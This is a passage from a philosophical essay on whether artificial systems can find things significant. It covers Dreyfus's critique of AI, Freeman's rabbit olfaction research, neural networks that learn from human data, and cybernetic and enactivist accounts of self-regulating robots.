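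The answer to the first of the five questions is therefore that these machines borrowed their sense of what mattered from their designers. On the second question, about the system's own past, Dreyfus's criticism is fair to Allen and Pengi but less fair to the field as a whole. Brooks mentions mobile robots that were already learning from rewards by 1990. Their designers still decided what counted as a reward, but the robots' own history affected what they did next.

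It is hard to say why a fixed set of relevant features should count against a robot. Dreyfus compared Brooks's robots to ants, and Merleau-Ponty thought that ants also respond in largely fixed ways. An ant's species determines what counts as food for it before it hatches. So if Allen has no environment in Merleau-Ponty's sense, the reason can't only be that something else fixed in advance what it responds to. But the ant needs its food, whereas Allen gets nothing from reaching the end of the corridor.

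### Merleau-Ponty's two opponents as programs

Dreyfus thought the two kinds of machine matched the two kinds of theory that Merleau-Ponty had rejected in 1945. He saw Minsky's approach as intellectualist, because the programs receive neutral facts and give them meaning by fitting them into a structure they already have, and Brooks's as empiricist, because the robots convert stimuli into responses.

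Merleau-Ponty objected to intellectualism that if the mind already has the structure of every object, attention has nothing left to discover. Minsky's frames have a related weakness. He defined a frame as a collection of questions to ask about a situation, so a program can notice only what answers one of its questions. Minsky wondered whether the world was regular enough for anyone to prepare the questions in advance, and thought the answer was "mixed". Labeling each object with its function would not help either. Following Heidegger, Dreyfus argued that "used for hammering" is just one more fact about a hammer, and leaves out the nails, the building work and the skill that give hammering its point.

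But Minsky was closer to Merleau-Ponty than this suggests. He wanted to explain the same experiences as the Gestalt psychologists, and one of his main examples was a cube. When a viewer moves to the right, the left face disappears. Minsky's program keeps its description of that face in a slot marked as invisible and recovers it when the viewer moves back. A new face that should now be in view has its own slot, which includes a suggestion to consider moving further right if the face can't be seen. A person who looks at a cube also expects it to have other sides and knows roughly how to see them. Minsky complained that his opponents' "holism" never turned into a technical proposal, and his account of the cube was such a proposal. Merleau-Ponty would have answered that the program only stores a suggestion to move and is not drawn around the cube as a viewer is.

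The label "empiricist" fits Brooks less well. Merleau-Ponty's empiricists build perceptions out of sensations and memories, and Brooks's robot Allen did not. Allen was more like the animal of the reflex theory that Merleau-Ponty criticized in *The Structure of Behavior*, whose behavior is a set of prepared reactions to particular stimuli. That comparison is also imperfect, because Allen's response to an open corridor depended on which of its layers was active. Pengi is even harder to classify, because it could chase a bee or not respond to the same bee, depending on what it was doing at the time.

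### Wheeler's defense and Brooks's doubts

The philosopher Michael Wheeler agreed with Dreyfus that research on the mind could settle the dispute between Descartes's view of it and Heidegger's, but he thought Dreyfus was wrong to look for the answer in the failures of symbolic AI. In *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), Wheeler argued that a new science of the mind along Heidegger's lines was already emerging in laboratories around the world, and that its successes, if they continued, would vindicate Heidegger.

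Wheeler defended what he called action-oriented representations, which contain little information and apply only to the task at hand. A street map represents a town neutrally and can serve any purpose, whereas the instruction "Turn left when you get to the bakery" represents the bakery only as a place to turn, from the point of view of someone walking home. Wheeler thought that much intelligent behavior uses action-oriented representations, and that in extreme cases the brain might guide behavior without any representation.

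Dreyfus replied that this brought the old problem back. A system with thousands of such instructions must still select the ones that apply now and keep track of which ones apply as circumstances change. He noted that Wheeler returned to the frame problem at the end of his book but offered no solution and asked readers to trust his "informed intuitions".

The objection is fair, but Dreyfus didn't have a solution either. By 2007 he had placed his hopes in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain responds to smells, though he wrote that only time would tell whether it was right. He also insisted that skilled action, at its most basic, uses no representations. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that people who had used a grabber went on reaching as if their arms were longer after they put it down. Wheeler could call whatever change practice had left in them an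 action-oriented representation, while Dreyfus would have had to explain why it wasn't one.

Some of this dispute is about words. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with one of Brooks's papers, quotes Brooks's protest that he had never advocated "absolutely no representation" and had rejected only the schemes of traditional AI. From the other side, Vera and Herbert Simon, whose programs Dreyfus had assessed thirty years earlier, disputed in *Situated Action* (1993) that symbolic models cannot explain rapid interaction with a changing environment. One can certainly describe "the bee I am chasing" as a symbol whose reference keeps changing, but this doesn't solve the problem of relevance, because Agre and Chapman still had to decide that the program should have such a symbol.

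Agre's later work suggests a better reply to Dreyfus. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) studied how people's habits and conventions simplify their tasks. A cook who always puts the knives back in the same drawer doesn't have to consider where they might be. People limit what can be relevant by arranging their surroundings, much as Shakey's builders did, so preparing an environment in advance is not in itself cheating. But the cook can rearrange her kitchen if it stops suiting her.

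In the 1990s Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to build a humanoid robot called Cog, which was supposed to speak, coordinate its eyes with its hands and protect itself from harm. According to Dreyfus, it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett blamed a shortage of graduate students and said that progress had been slower than expected. Dreyfus answered that students wouldn't have left a project that was making progress, which is a weak argument, since students leave good projects for many reasons. Brooks was more troubled than Dennett. In 1997 he wrote that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it", and wondered whether artificial systems lacked something essential in the way the parts of living things interact.

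### Limits of engineering and limits of principle

AI researchers have often accused Dreyfus of mistaking the limits of the programs of his day for limits of computers in general. His record is mixed. Simon's prediction for 1985 was badly wrong, and Dreyfus had explained why such predictions would fail when few others did. But he also doubted that symbolic programs could reach the level of human experts, and in 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Brey defends him by arguing that chess, unlike medicine, can be treated as an almost entirely formal problem, with a finite number of moves to search. This is true of chess, but the argument would have been more convincing as a prediction, because no success can count against critics who decide that a task was formal only after a program succeeds at it.

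Brey also listed things that no program could do in 2001, including answering open-ended questions about a text and interpreting images. Programs now do both, mostly by learning from enormous numbers of examples instead of following hand-written rules. So the list is no longer evidence of a limit on computers, although it still counts against the hope of writing common sense down as rules.

Dreyfus's position in 2007 was partly a claim about engineering. He accepted that a digital computer could simulate a brain like the one in Freeman's model. But he argued that what is significant to people depends on their needs, size, pains, ways of moving and culture, so a program would need a detailed model of a body and motivations like ours. He thought no one had any chance of building one. He may have been right, but the regress of frames doesn't prove it. He also didn't explain why a machine would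 need a body like ours, given that an ant finds its way around with a very different one.

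## A rabbit's sense of smell and artificial neural networks: significance without stored facts

Dreyfus placed his hopes in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who spent more than thirty years at the University of California, Berkeley, studying how animals recognize smells. Dreyfus thought Freeman had shown how a brain could respond to what matters without storing facts and searching through them. He thought artificial neural networks did something similar, but that without bodies they would almost certainly never learn to see the likenesses people see.

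### What Freeman recorded

Because air swirls inside the nose, each sniff excites only a few of the many receptor cells sensitive to a scent, and they differ from sniff to sniff. Yet an animal recognizes the scent in a fraction of a second. In *The Physiology of Perception*, Freeman (1991) asks how the brain can treat signals from different cells as signs of the same scent.

The receptors send their signals to the olfactory bulb, a structure at the front of the brain. *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* (Skarda and Freeman, 1987) describes recordings from five thirsty rabbits. Each rabbit had a grid of 64 electrodes covering about a fifth of the bulb's surface, and each electrode picked up the average activity of thousands of nearby cells. One smell came two seconds before a drink of water, and the rabbits learned to lick when they smelled it. Another smell was not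 followed by water, and they only sniffed.

When a rabbit inhaled a familiar smell, every electrode recorded a burst of waves with the same rhythm. The shape of the waves varied from sniff to sniff, even for the same smell, but the pattern of strong and weak waves across the grid stayed the same. Freeman drew this pattern as a contour map. The researchers could identify the inhaled smell from these maps far more often than by chance. This worked for the four rabbits that had learned to tell the two smells apart but failed for the fifth, which had not.

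The maps depended on the rabbit's training as well as the chemistry of the smell. After a rabbit had learned to associate sawdust with a reward, sawdust always produced the same map. When the rabbit then learned to recognize banana, sawdust began to produce a different one. Freeman concluded that the bulb helps to give smells their meaning for the animal. He wrote in 1991 that the maps change "strikingly" when the reward changes, but in the 1987 paper the change amounted to only about 7 percent of the variation between sessions in which the training had stayed the same.

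### A ball in a landscape

Freeman's explanation begins with the rabbit's needs. A hungry or frightened rabbit sniffs around, and its arousal makes the cells of the bulb more sensitive. If it finds food, its brain releases chemicals that strengthen the connections between cells that were active together. These cells, perhaps 1 to 5 percent of the total, form an assembly. The next time the smell excites any few of them, they excite the rest of the assembly, and the activity spreads across the whole bulb and settles into the pattern for that smell.

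Such a pattern is an attractor, a form of activity into which a system settles from many different starting points. Those starting points make up the attractor's basin. The system is like a ball in a hilly landscape, which rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the valley's sides. The bottom is the attractor and the sides are the basin. Two sniffs of the same carrot excite different receptors, so they start the ball in different places, but within the same valley. When the rabbit learns a new smell, the landscape gains a valley and all the other valleys shift a little.

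Between sniffs, the landscape flattens and the bulb returns to what Freeman called chaos, activity that looks random but has a hidden order. He thought this kept the rabbit from getting stuck. A new smell doesn't lead to any existing valley, so the bulb stays in a disorderly state, which Skarda and Freeman call a "deterministic 'I don't know' state". A new pattern can then form from it.

Freeman measured the maps but inferred the attractors, partly from a computer model whose equations produced similar waves. The model needed three kinds of connection between cells that nobody had directly demonstrated, and Skarda and Freeman acknowledged that later findings about these connections could refute the model. They also inferred that every cell in the bulb takes part in recognizing every smell, based on a rhythm that all the electrodes recorded.

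### How Dreyfus matched the rabbit to Merleau-Ponty

Dreyfus made the comparison in *Intelligence without Representation* (2002) and worked it out point by point in 2007. The intentional arc, which ties a person's past to how things look now, was the easier half of the comparison. A rabbit's earlier dealings with carrots have shaped the landscape, so the smell of a carrot makes the rabbit ready to eat without it having to retrieve a memory of any particular carrot. Because each new valley shifts the others, whatever the rabbit learns slightly changes its response to everything else.

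Maximal grip was harder to explain. A visitor to a gallery moves to the best distance from a picture without knowing beforehand what that distance is. Dreyfus compares this to the children's game in which one player searches for an object and another calls out "hot" or "cold". The searcher doesn't need to know where the object is, but the other player does, and it is hard to see what could play that part in the brain. Dreyfus answers that the slope of the landscape provides the guidance. A ball rolls toward the bottom of a valley although nothing in the ball or the valley represents where the bottom is. In the same way, he suggests, a tennis player's brain activity moves toward a low point in the landscape as she swings, and she feels the remaining distance as tension.

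Freeman thought the brain never comes to rest in a valley but soon moves on to the next, and Dreyfus accepted this as a correction to Merleau-Ponty's talk of equilibrium. But he suspected that Freeman's talk of the brain's "expectations" was bad phenomenology, and he proposed another mechanism. Freeman's and Merleau-Ponty's theories therefore fit together partly because Dreyfus revised them.

The tennis player example also goes well beyond Freeman's research on rabbits. Freeman recorded from the olfactory bulb, which processes smell, whereas maximal grip concerns movement. Skarda and Freeman acknowledge that their model doesn't describe how the bulb's activity and the animal's movements affect each other. Freeman also didn't claim to know in detail how stronger connections give rise to an attractor.

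Dreyfus writes that the rabbit "presumably" experiences these changes in its brain as being drawn toward a better grip, but even a perfect match would not show this, because the recordings contain no evidence about what the rabbit experiences. If someone objects that they rarely feel such a pull, he replies that a radio beacon is also silent while a plane stays on course. This makes the claim very hard to test, since it holds whether or not someone feels a tension.

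Dreyfus compares the brain to a river finding its way downhill. He also takes from Merleau-Ponty the analogy of a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere without representing one. But nothing matters to a river or a bubble. If similar structure were enough for significance, Freeman's computer model would have found its simulated smells significant. Skarda and Freeman suggest a more useful comparison. A storm organizes itself, as a rabbit does, but only the rabbit's activity is constrained by the need to keep itself in good condition. This difference comes from the rabbit's needs and can't be found in the shape of the landscape alone.

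### Whether an attractor is a representation

Dreyfus conceded that an attractor is a representation in a "very weak sense", because it incorporates past experience and leads to action on the basis of it. Many neuroscientists would require little more to call something a representation. Researchers can tell from the pattern which smell the rabbit inhaled, and the pattern depends on learning and helps to guide licking. Freeman avoided the word because the pattern changes when the smell's meaning for the animal changes, so it doesn't stand for the smell alone. But it could stand for the smell as a sign of water, which would make it much like the action-oriented representations that Dreyfus had criticized in Wheeler's work.

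Dreyfus has a better point, which doesn't depend on the word. In Freeman's model, the rabbit's brain doesn't look up an entry for carrots and then work out what to do about them. The regress of frames arose because a program had to select the right stored description, and the rabbit doesn't have to select one.

Leidlmair (2008), in *Heideggerian AI*, objects that Dreyfus's radical rejection of representation leaves it unclear how people come to know *that* something is the case, as opposed to knowing *how* to do something. Someone who smells gas may open a window out of habit, but they can also tell the landlord that the boiler was leaking yesterday. Dreyfus had partly anticipated this objection in 2007, when he said he was setting aside uniquely human meaning to concentrate on the significance we share with animals. That is a fair restriction, but it means we can't conclude from the rabbit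 example that human thought as a whole works without representations.

### How Freeman's account has fared

If the bulb has attractors, gradually changing one smell into another should make its activity jump from one pattern to the other. Khan, Thattai and Bhalla (2008) tested this in rats in *Odor Representations in the Rat Olfactory Bulb Change Smoothly with Morphing Stimuli*. They presented one pure odor, then four mixtures containing more and more of a second odor, then the second odor alone. The cells' responses mostly changed smoothly. A model that added the effects of air and the two odors fitted 33 of the 41 sequences.

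The result counts against attractors in the bulb, but Khan and colleagues recorded single cells and say that their data are not directly comparable with Freeman's. The rats were also under anesthesia. In Freeman's account, the learned attractors appear only in a motivated animal, so he could reply that an unconscious rat, which isn't looking for anything, wouldn't show them.

Other models, such as *A spiking neural network model of self-organized pattern recognition* (2014), place the attractors one stage further on, in the olfactory cortex. In *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, Hu, Temiz and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the corresponding part of the zebrafish brain. They trained fish to expect food after one amino acid and not after another, then recorded activity in the fish's brains outside the body. An attractor should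 make responses to the same smell more alike than the signals coming in from the bulb, but the responses were more variable. Activity in an attractor should also continue for a while after the input stops, but when the researchers silenced the bulb, the activity died away about as fast as a single cell loses its charge. Hu and colleagues found no obvious sign of attractors, though they don't rule them out in general.

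Learning still reorganized the fish's responses. The patterns for the two trained smells became easier to tell apart from other patterns, and so did the pattern for a third amino acid not used in training. Fish whose brains separated the patterns more clearly had also been better at telling the smells apart. The distances between the patterns for bile acids, which are chemically quite different from amino acids, hardly changed. So there is good evidence that learning about one smell changes the response to related ones, but less evidence for Freeman's stronger claim that it changes the response to all smells. Dreyfus needed this part of Freeman's account to explain the intentional arc. The evidence is weaker for the attractors, which he needed to explain maximal grip.

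Freeman's general outlook still has supporters. In *Wider Than the Sky*, Barwich, Firestein and Dietrich (2025) argue that neuroscientists have relied too heavily on the idea that the brain maps the world onto its own surface, an idea that raises the question of who reads the map. Their main counterexample is smell, because the brain's responses to odors have no fixed layout and change with experience.

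### Networks that learn from examples

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Leidlmair gives the example of a network that learns to recognize the letter A. Engineers show it many letters, and after each wrong answer an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly, so that the same letter would now produce a better answer. Eventually the network can recognize an A in handwriting that wasn't in the examples. The earlier letters affect its answer only through the adjustments made to the connections. The network doesn't compare the new letter with them and need not have stored them.

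Dreyfus thought networks shared this feature with the intentional arc. Merleau-Ponty's objection about how an experience calls up the right memories doesn't apply to a network, because a network doesn't call up memories. Dreyfus added that in more elaborate networks, the response also depends on the state earlier inputs have left the units in, much as an expert comes to a situation with a certain perspective on it.

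Skarda and Freeman welcomed these networks but thought that most of them lacked the rabbit's "I don't know" state. A network with only two possible answers, A and B, will classify a C as one or the other. Skarda and Freeman accepted that engineers could add such features.

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) extend the comparison to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. They think Dreyfus moved too quickly from descriptions of experience to claims about the brain. Their "computational phenomenology" compares what people experience with how trained networks perform similar tasks, leaving the brain out. They liken training to what Merleau-Ponty called sedimentation, in which past experiences settle into habits instead of remaining separate memories, and they describe a network as seeking an optimal grip on its data.

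One of their cases is the upside-down face, which Merleau-Ponty found monstrous. A network that has seen only upright faces also fails on upside-down ones. If it had translated the face into symbols, they argue, it could have reversed the rotation. They also cite Sartre's remark that one can picture the Pantheon without being able to count its columns, and point out that images generated by networks are often similarly indefinite.

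These comparisons are suggestive but loose. Anything that learns from a narrow set of examples may fail on unusual ones, and the network isn't disturbed by a face it fails to recognize. Beckmann and colleagues emphasize that habits and networks are both opaque, but a badly written program can be opaque too. They acknowledge that a network's processing lacks the lived time of perception, in which the eyes follow a route over a face. The connections in the networks they describe are also fixed once training ends, whereas a person's habits keep changing with experience. The "grip" a network achieves is a good score on a measure that an engineer chose.

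### "Hopelessly stupid"

Dreyfus saw a more basic difficulty in the fact that everything resembles everything else in some respect. A plum resembles a billiard ball in shape, a bruise in color, and the moon in being less than a million miles from London. If a network that has learned to recognize cups accepts a watering can, its designers will say that it has failed to generalize. But one could equally well say that it was sorting by a different similarity all along, perhaps by whether things had a handle.

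*Intelligence without Representation* gives three reasons why people nevertheless generalize in roughly the same way, all of which involve the body. Human brains have a common structure, which makes some things look constant from the start. Human bodies also determine what people come across early and often. For example, people notice things within reach first, and things they can grip in similar ways seem alike to them. Finally, people find similar things satisfying and learn to group the situations and responses that lead to satisfaction.

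A network without a body has no front or back, no preferred way of moving, and no feelings about its successes and failures. Dreyfus thought the odds were "overwhelming" that it would not learn to see the similarities we see or to tell what is relevant to us. He wrote that the human world leaves disembodied creatures "looking to us hopelessly stupid".

Dreyfus was wrong about this. Networks without bodies, trained on enormous amounts of human writing and pictures, now converse, write software and describe photographs, and people routinely rely on them to pick out what is relevant. Dreyfus's own example of the problem of relevance was a bet on a horse that is allergic to goldenrod, when goldenrod is in flower all around the track. A current language model that is told these two facts will warn against the bet.

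### Which premise failed

Dreyfus was probably right that a learner needs something to narrow down the possible similarities, and he may also have been right that, in people, the body does much of the narrowing. But a learner without a body can get these constraints from people who have bodies, so he was wrong to conclude that it must lack them.

All three of his constraints shape the data people produce. People describe a white shirt in shadow as white, so their writing reflects the constancies built into their perception. They write more about door handles than about the undersides of tables, and they photograph things from about the distance at which those things look best. They call both a beanbag and a throne a seat because they sit on both. When they label examples or correct a network's answers, they also supply a standard of success.

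Beckmann and colleagues describe a network called RotNet that illustrates this well, although they discuss it for another purpose. Its designers rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained it to identify the angle. It learned to rely on the objects in the scene, especially faces. Nobody had to label the pictures, but the method works only because the photographers mostly held their cameras upright. Dreyfus said a disembodied network would lack the distinction between up and down, but RotNet learned it from the photographers' posture.

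People also learn from others which things are alike. Leidlmair thinks Dreyfus exaggerates how far people learn directly from their situation, and mentions Kaspar Hauser, the nineteenth-century youth said to have grown up in isolation. A child learns from adults not to group whales with fish, but the child's body also plays a part in this learning.

It is also possible that the second premise is false, and that many of the similarities we notice are there for any good learner to find. Researchers could investigate this by training a network on pictures from cameras that no one had aimed, tumbling at random through streets and fields, and seeing whether it still grouped things as we do. Even if it did, it might be using different similarities from ours, as the case of the cup and the watering can shows.

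Human data can convey the third constraint indirectly, through a record of what people found satisfying. A network can learn from this record without being satisfied by anything itself. That was enough to prove Dreyfus's prediction wrong, because the prediction was about how such a system would appear to us.

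## Self-regulating machines: whether anything can matter to an artificial system

Unlike a network that learns from a record of what satisfied people, some machines have something of their own to maintain. In the 1940s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, began building devices that corrected their own internal states whenever something disturbed them. Merleau-Ponty knew about cybernetics and disliked the philosophy that came with it.

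### Merleau-Ponty on cybernetics

Merleau-Ponty's essay *Eye and Mind* appeared in January 1961, a few months before he died. It opens by criticizing scientists who treat everything as material for their operations. He writes that once a model has worked for one kind of problem, they try it on all the others. Cybernetics is his example of where this leads. Its followers explain human creations as products of a natural information process, but they model that process on machines that humans created.

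Merleau-Ponty is objecting here to a way of explaining people, and he does not go on to argue that a machine could never have a world. He fears that people who understood themselves through a few abstract measurements would enter "a sleep, or a nightmare, from which there is no awakening". He wants scientists to return to "that actual body I call mine", but he grants that one may "legitimately" think of a possible body as an information machine. A few pages later he calls our eyes "computers of the world".

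The circularity he complains of may be harmless. People invented the pump too, and physiologists still learned a good deal by comparing the heart with it, because hearts and pumps do the same job. The question remains whether a self-regulating machine does the same job as a living body.

In the essay, Merleau-Ponty answers that the actual body sees and is seen, and touches itself touching. He imagines a body whose eyes could not see any part of it and whose hands could not feel it, and concludes that "there would be no humanity." But he denies both that the right arrangement of parts produces humanity and that a spirit enters an automaton from elsewhere. So a robot with a camera pointed at its own arm would not meet his condition, and he doesn't describe one that would.

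Merleau-Ponty had discussed information and communication at more length in his lectures on nature at the Collège de France between 1956 and 1960, which include a part on models of the living being. The lectures survive mostly as an unknown listener's notes, so the exact wording may not be his. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Nature Course Notes from the College de France*, they broadly concern where embodied experience and agency fit "between brute nature and pure spirit". He had already argued in *The Structure of Behavior* that living things differ from nonliving ones in their organization, which was exactly what cyberneticians studied. He could therefore hardly object that machines lack some special ingredient.

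### The homeostat and the tortoises

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed his homeostat in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the currents reaching the other three. As long as a magnet stayed near the middle of its range, its unit kept the same wiring. If the magnet swung too far, a stepping switch kept changing how the unit responded to the others until the magnet settled. Ashby had taken the switch settings from a table of random numbers. Each switch had 25 positions, which gave the machine 390,625 possible combinations.

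If someone reverses a connection in the homeostat, so that a current that used to push a magnet back now pushes it further out, the magnet leaves its range and the switch steps through a few settings until all four magnets come to rest. *Mortal Computation* (2023) adds that the homeostat could also cope with a cut wire, because the switch could substitute another circuit. The parts that did the selecting had no understanding of the process they controlled. Later versions stored settings that had worked before, so they settled faster.

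The homeostat's adjustment to a cut wire resembles the way Merleau-Ponty's insect substitutes another leg for a missing one. He denied that a ready-made safety mechanism could explain the substitution. The homeostat had no such mechanism for a cut wire either, since Ashby had provided only a way to keep changing its settings until it stabilized.

Ashby meant the machine to illustrate a theory of animals. In *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010) explain that, in this theory, an animal's behavior is adaptive if it keeps certain "essential variables" within physiological limits. Some variables, such as blood oxygen, can directly kill the animal if they leave those limits, while others, such as heat on the skin, only warn of a threat. When an essential variable crosses its limit, the animal's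 organization changes until the variable is back within range.

Unlike the stationary homeostat, the machines built by the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter moved about. *On Artificial Life and Emergent Computation in Physical Substrates* (2020) describes his two electronic "tortoises" of 1950, Elsie and Elmer, which went toward dim light and away from bright light, a preference that changed with the state of their batteries. *Épigraphe*, a short French text about them, describes their behavior in terms of both appetite and battery charge. In its account, the tortoises look for bright light in order to eat. When their belly is full (or, if one prefers, when their batteries are charged), they want a soft light to rest in. Looking for it tires them (or drains the batteries), and soon they are hungry and look for bright light again.

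The writer treats the two descriptions as interchangeable, but a failed hunt has different consequences for the machine and the animal. Walter could restart a tortoise with a flat battery by carrying it to the charger the next morning, but nobody can revive an animal that has starved.

### Robots that recover from inverted vision

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a researcher in artificial life, built a simulated robot based on Ashby's idea in 2000. He was imitating a 1962 experiment by the psychologist James Taylor, in which a man gradually learned to act normally while wearing spectacles that distorted his visual field. Di Paolo's robot had to approach lights using two light sensors, two motors and a small neural network. He produced the network with an evolutionary procedure that randomly varied the settings of many robots, kept those that did better and repeated this over many generations.

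He then swapped the left and right sensors, so a robot that had steered toward lights should now steer away from them. The robots did lose the lights at first, but given enough time some began to approach them again.

Santos and colleagues built a close variant ten years later, and its workings are easy to follow. The robot is a disk 8 units across, and the light appears between 40 and 80 units away. Three nodes, all connected to one another, control it. The activity *y* of each node changes according to

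τ · d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + Σ *w* · *z* + Σ *s* · *I*

where τ sets how slowly the node reacts, *z* is the output of each node, *w* is the strength of the connection from it, *I* is the signal from each light sensor and *s* is the strength of that signal's effect. Without any input, the activity dies away.

The connections obey a separate rule, which does the work of Ashby's stepping switch. While a node's activity, adjusted by a constant, lies between −2 and 2, the connections leading into it stay as they are. Outside that range they start to change. One version of the rule is

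Δ*w* = δ · η · *p* · *z*ⱼ · *z*ᵢ

in which *z*ⱼ and *z*ᵢ are the outputs of the two connected nodes, η is a rate set by evolution and δ stops the connection from growing too strong. The factor *p* is zero inside the range, so nothing changes there. The rule contains no term for the light or for whether the robot is getting closer to it.

Santos and colleagues ran their best robot 10,000 times, for 15,000 seconds of simulated time per run, and swapped its sensors every 250 seconds. After the first swap it mostly turned in circles. Its score for approaching the light with swapped sensors began near 0 and rose steadily over the first 10,000 seconds, while its score with normal sensors stayed near 1. Its internal activity came back within bounds later than its behavior improved, mainly between 5,000 and 10,000 seconds. By the end the robot reached the light with normal or swapped sensors, and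 it could switch between them without its activity going out of bounds.

Adapting to the swap had a side effect: it changed how the robot performed the original task. With normal sensors the robot still went to the light, but through a different pattern of activity. In terms of the ball in a landscape, learning had reshaped the valleys. The valleys also moved whenever the robot did, because its movement changed what its sensors received, so the ball never reached the place it was rolling toward.

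### Whether recovery was built in

Di Paolo's result is more interesting than the later one in this respect. He bred his robots only with normal vision, selecting those that approached lights and kept their internal activity within bounds. None of their ancestors had experienced swapped sensors, so evolution could not have stored a solution. But it had linked the two traits, so that a successful robot's activity was stable while it approached lights and tended to become unstable when it failed to. After the swap, the connections kept changing until the activity was stable again, and the arrangements that made it stable often brought the robot to the light.

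Recovery was not programmed in, and it was not guaranteed because the link could fail. A robot might settle into stable activity while ignoring the lights, and the rule would then not change it.

Santos and colleagues, on the other hand, bred their robots to adapt. Their scoring even rewarded a robot for failing with swapped sensors in the first half of its life and succeeding in the second. The robots still had to find the final connections themselves, but evolution had selected them to do so at a set time.

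Both experiments clearly show that a system's own past changes how it responds, but they do much less to settle whether anything is at stake for it. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) argues that systems of Ashby's kind reorganize to preserve "internal norms", and that this brings cybernetics close to the idea that living things have purposes of their own. The limits are inside the robot, but a node whose activity reaches 3 is in no danger, whereas an animal dies when its blood runs short of oxygen. If the researchers had chosen a different range, the robot would have reorganized to stay within that one. Di Paolo did not think his robots had purposes in the way animals do.

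### Why things matter to a living system

Di Paolo belongs to the enactive school, which began with the biologist Francisco Varela and his colleagues. Enactivists hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. The philosopher Evan Thompson, in *Précis of Mind in Life*, describes his version of enactivism as an attempt to update Merleau-Ponty's approach to consciousness and nature. Enactivists mainly develop the idea of vital norms, the conditions under which an organism functions well, and try to explain where these norms come from.

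The usual enactivist example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. The sugar has the same chemical structure whether or not any bacteria are near, but it is food only for something that can live on it. The bacterium's membrane holds its chemicals together, and reactions among those chemicals make the membrane. Enactivists call such a system autonomous, meaning that its processes depend on one another and together form a distinct unit. They also call it precarious, because each process would run down without the others, so a bacterium, unlike a stone, has to stay active to keep existing.

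Some events therefore help the bacterium to continue and others threaten it, whatever an observer thinks. If it can register the difference and act on it, it evaluates its surroundings by what they mean for its existence. Enactivists call this sense-making. The ability to act on the difference is essential, because a candle flame also keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, and nothing seems to matter to a flame. Unlike the bacterium, which changes direction when the sugar thins out, the flame doesn't do anything new when the wax runs low.

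The enactive argument gives a good account of why an organism has something to lose, but a weaker account of how the organism comes to care. Something can arguably be good for an organism without mattering to it. Rain is good for a lawn, but most people would hesitate to say that it matters to the lawn, and it isn't obvious that a bacterium is so different just because it swims. Many enactivists attribute sense-making to all living things, plants included. Merleau-Ponty would probably have disagreed, since he refused to count even an amoeba's reactions as behavior, and in *The Structure of Behavior* he wrote that "the word 'life' does not have the same meaning in animality and humanity".

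### What enactive AI would require

Tom Froese, one of the three researchers behind the 2010 robot, had set out the consequences for machines a year earlier with Tom Ziemke, in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that giving a program a body, sensors and motors does not make its goals its own. To have its own goals, a system must generate its own identity as a distinct unit, as the bacterium does when it makes its membrane. It must also actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to the conditions it needs to continue existing.

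The 2010 robot partly meets the second requirement, since it reorganizes when a variable leaves its limits, but it does not meet the first at all. The computer keeps all three nodes in existence whatever they do, even if the robot spins in circles for its whole life. An engineer can't fix this by adding a component, because the system would not have produced that component itself. Froese and Ziemke concluded that designers would have to create conditions in which systems that produce their own parts could form themselves.

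In 2007 Dreyfus required a model of a body and motivations like ours, which combines two demands, that a machine have needs and that those needs be like ours. If the enactivists are right that things matter to a bacterium, whose needs are hardly like ours, the second demand is too strong as a condition for significance in general. It is more plausible as a condition for finding the same things significant that people do. A machine that needed electricity and dry joints might find a power socket inviting and a puddle alarming, but a chair just an obstacle.

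Dreyfus also asked for less than the enactivists do in one respect, since he would have accepted a *model* of a body. A program can simulate hunger by lowering a number every second, but the computer runs equally well when the number reaches zero. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) follows Nasuto and Bishop's criticism of "tin-can robotics" and argues that hunger, pain, drives and metabolic demands give an organism's situation a significance that computational systems wholly lack. It adds that a robot's sensors only deliver symbols to a computation that remains cut off from the world.

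The second argument doesn't apply to every machine. The homeostat was a set of magnets and currents that acted directly on one another, with no symbols and no program. If nothing mattered to it, the reason has to be something like the one given in the first argument, that it had no needs.

### Whether a goal is enough

Others think that an agent with goals already has what significance requires. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) propose that a symbol gets its meaning for an agent when the agent experiences situations in which using the symbol is relevant, and that the agent's goals determine what is relevant. The agent may acquire its motivations or get them from a designer, but they insist that the designer must not also supply the meanings, which the programmers of the robot Shakey did.

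They support this with a principle from the philosopher David Chalmers, that a simulation of something can be the real thing if being that thing depends only on how the system is organized. An artificial heart made of plastic and metal really pumps blood, but a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Enactivists can accept the principle and deny that it applies to a simulated bacterium, because they think being precarious depends on real processes that would run down.

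A chess program shows why explaining significance by goals is attractive and what that explanation leaves out. The program's goal makes an exposed king highly relevant and the color of the board irrelevant. But if a programmer changes the sign of one number, the program will search for losing moves as thoroughly as it searched for winning ones. One might conclude that the goal was never the program's own.

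That conclusion is too quick, because something similar can happen to animals. Rats infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma* can lose their fear of the smell of cats and even approach it, but nobody infers that a healthy rat's fear is not its own. The rat still differs from the chess program because it maintains itself. Losing its fear makes it more likely to be eaten, which is bad for it even if it is now drawn to the smell, while nothing is bad for the program except by the standard of its current goal.

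But the infected rat still goes toward the smell. What attracts it depends on its motivation, even when this works against its survival. So the defenders of goals are right that survival doesn't determine what matters to an animal at a given moment. They still have to explain why the smell matters to the rat when nothing matters to a thermostat correcting the temperature, and Nunes and Antunes's definition doesn't distinguish the two cases. The obvious suggestion is that they differ because the rat feels something.

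### Robots with something to lose

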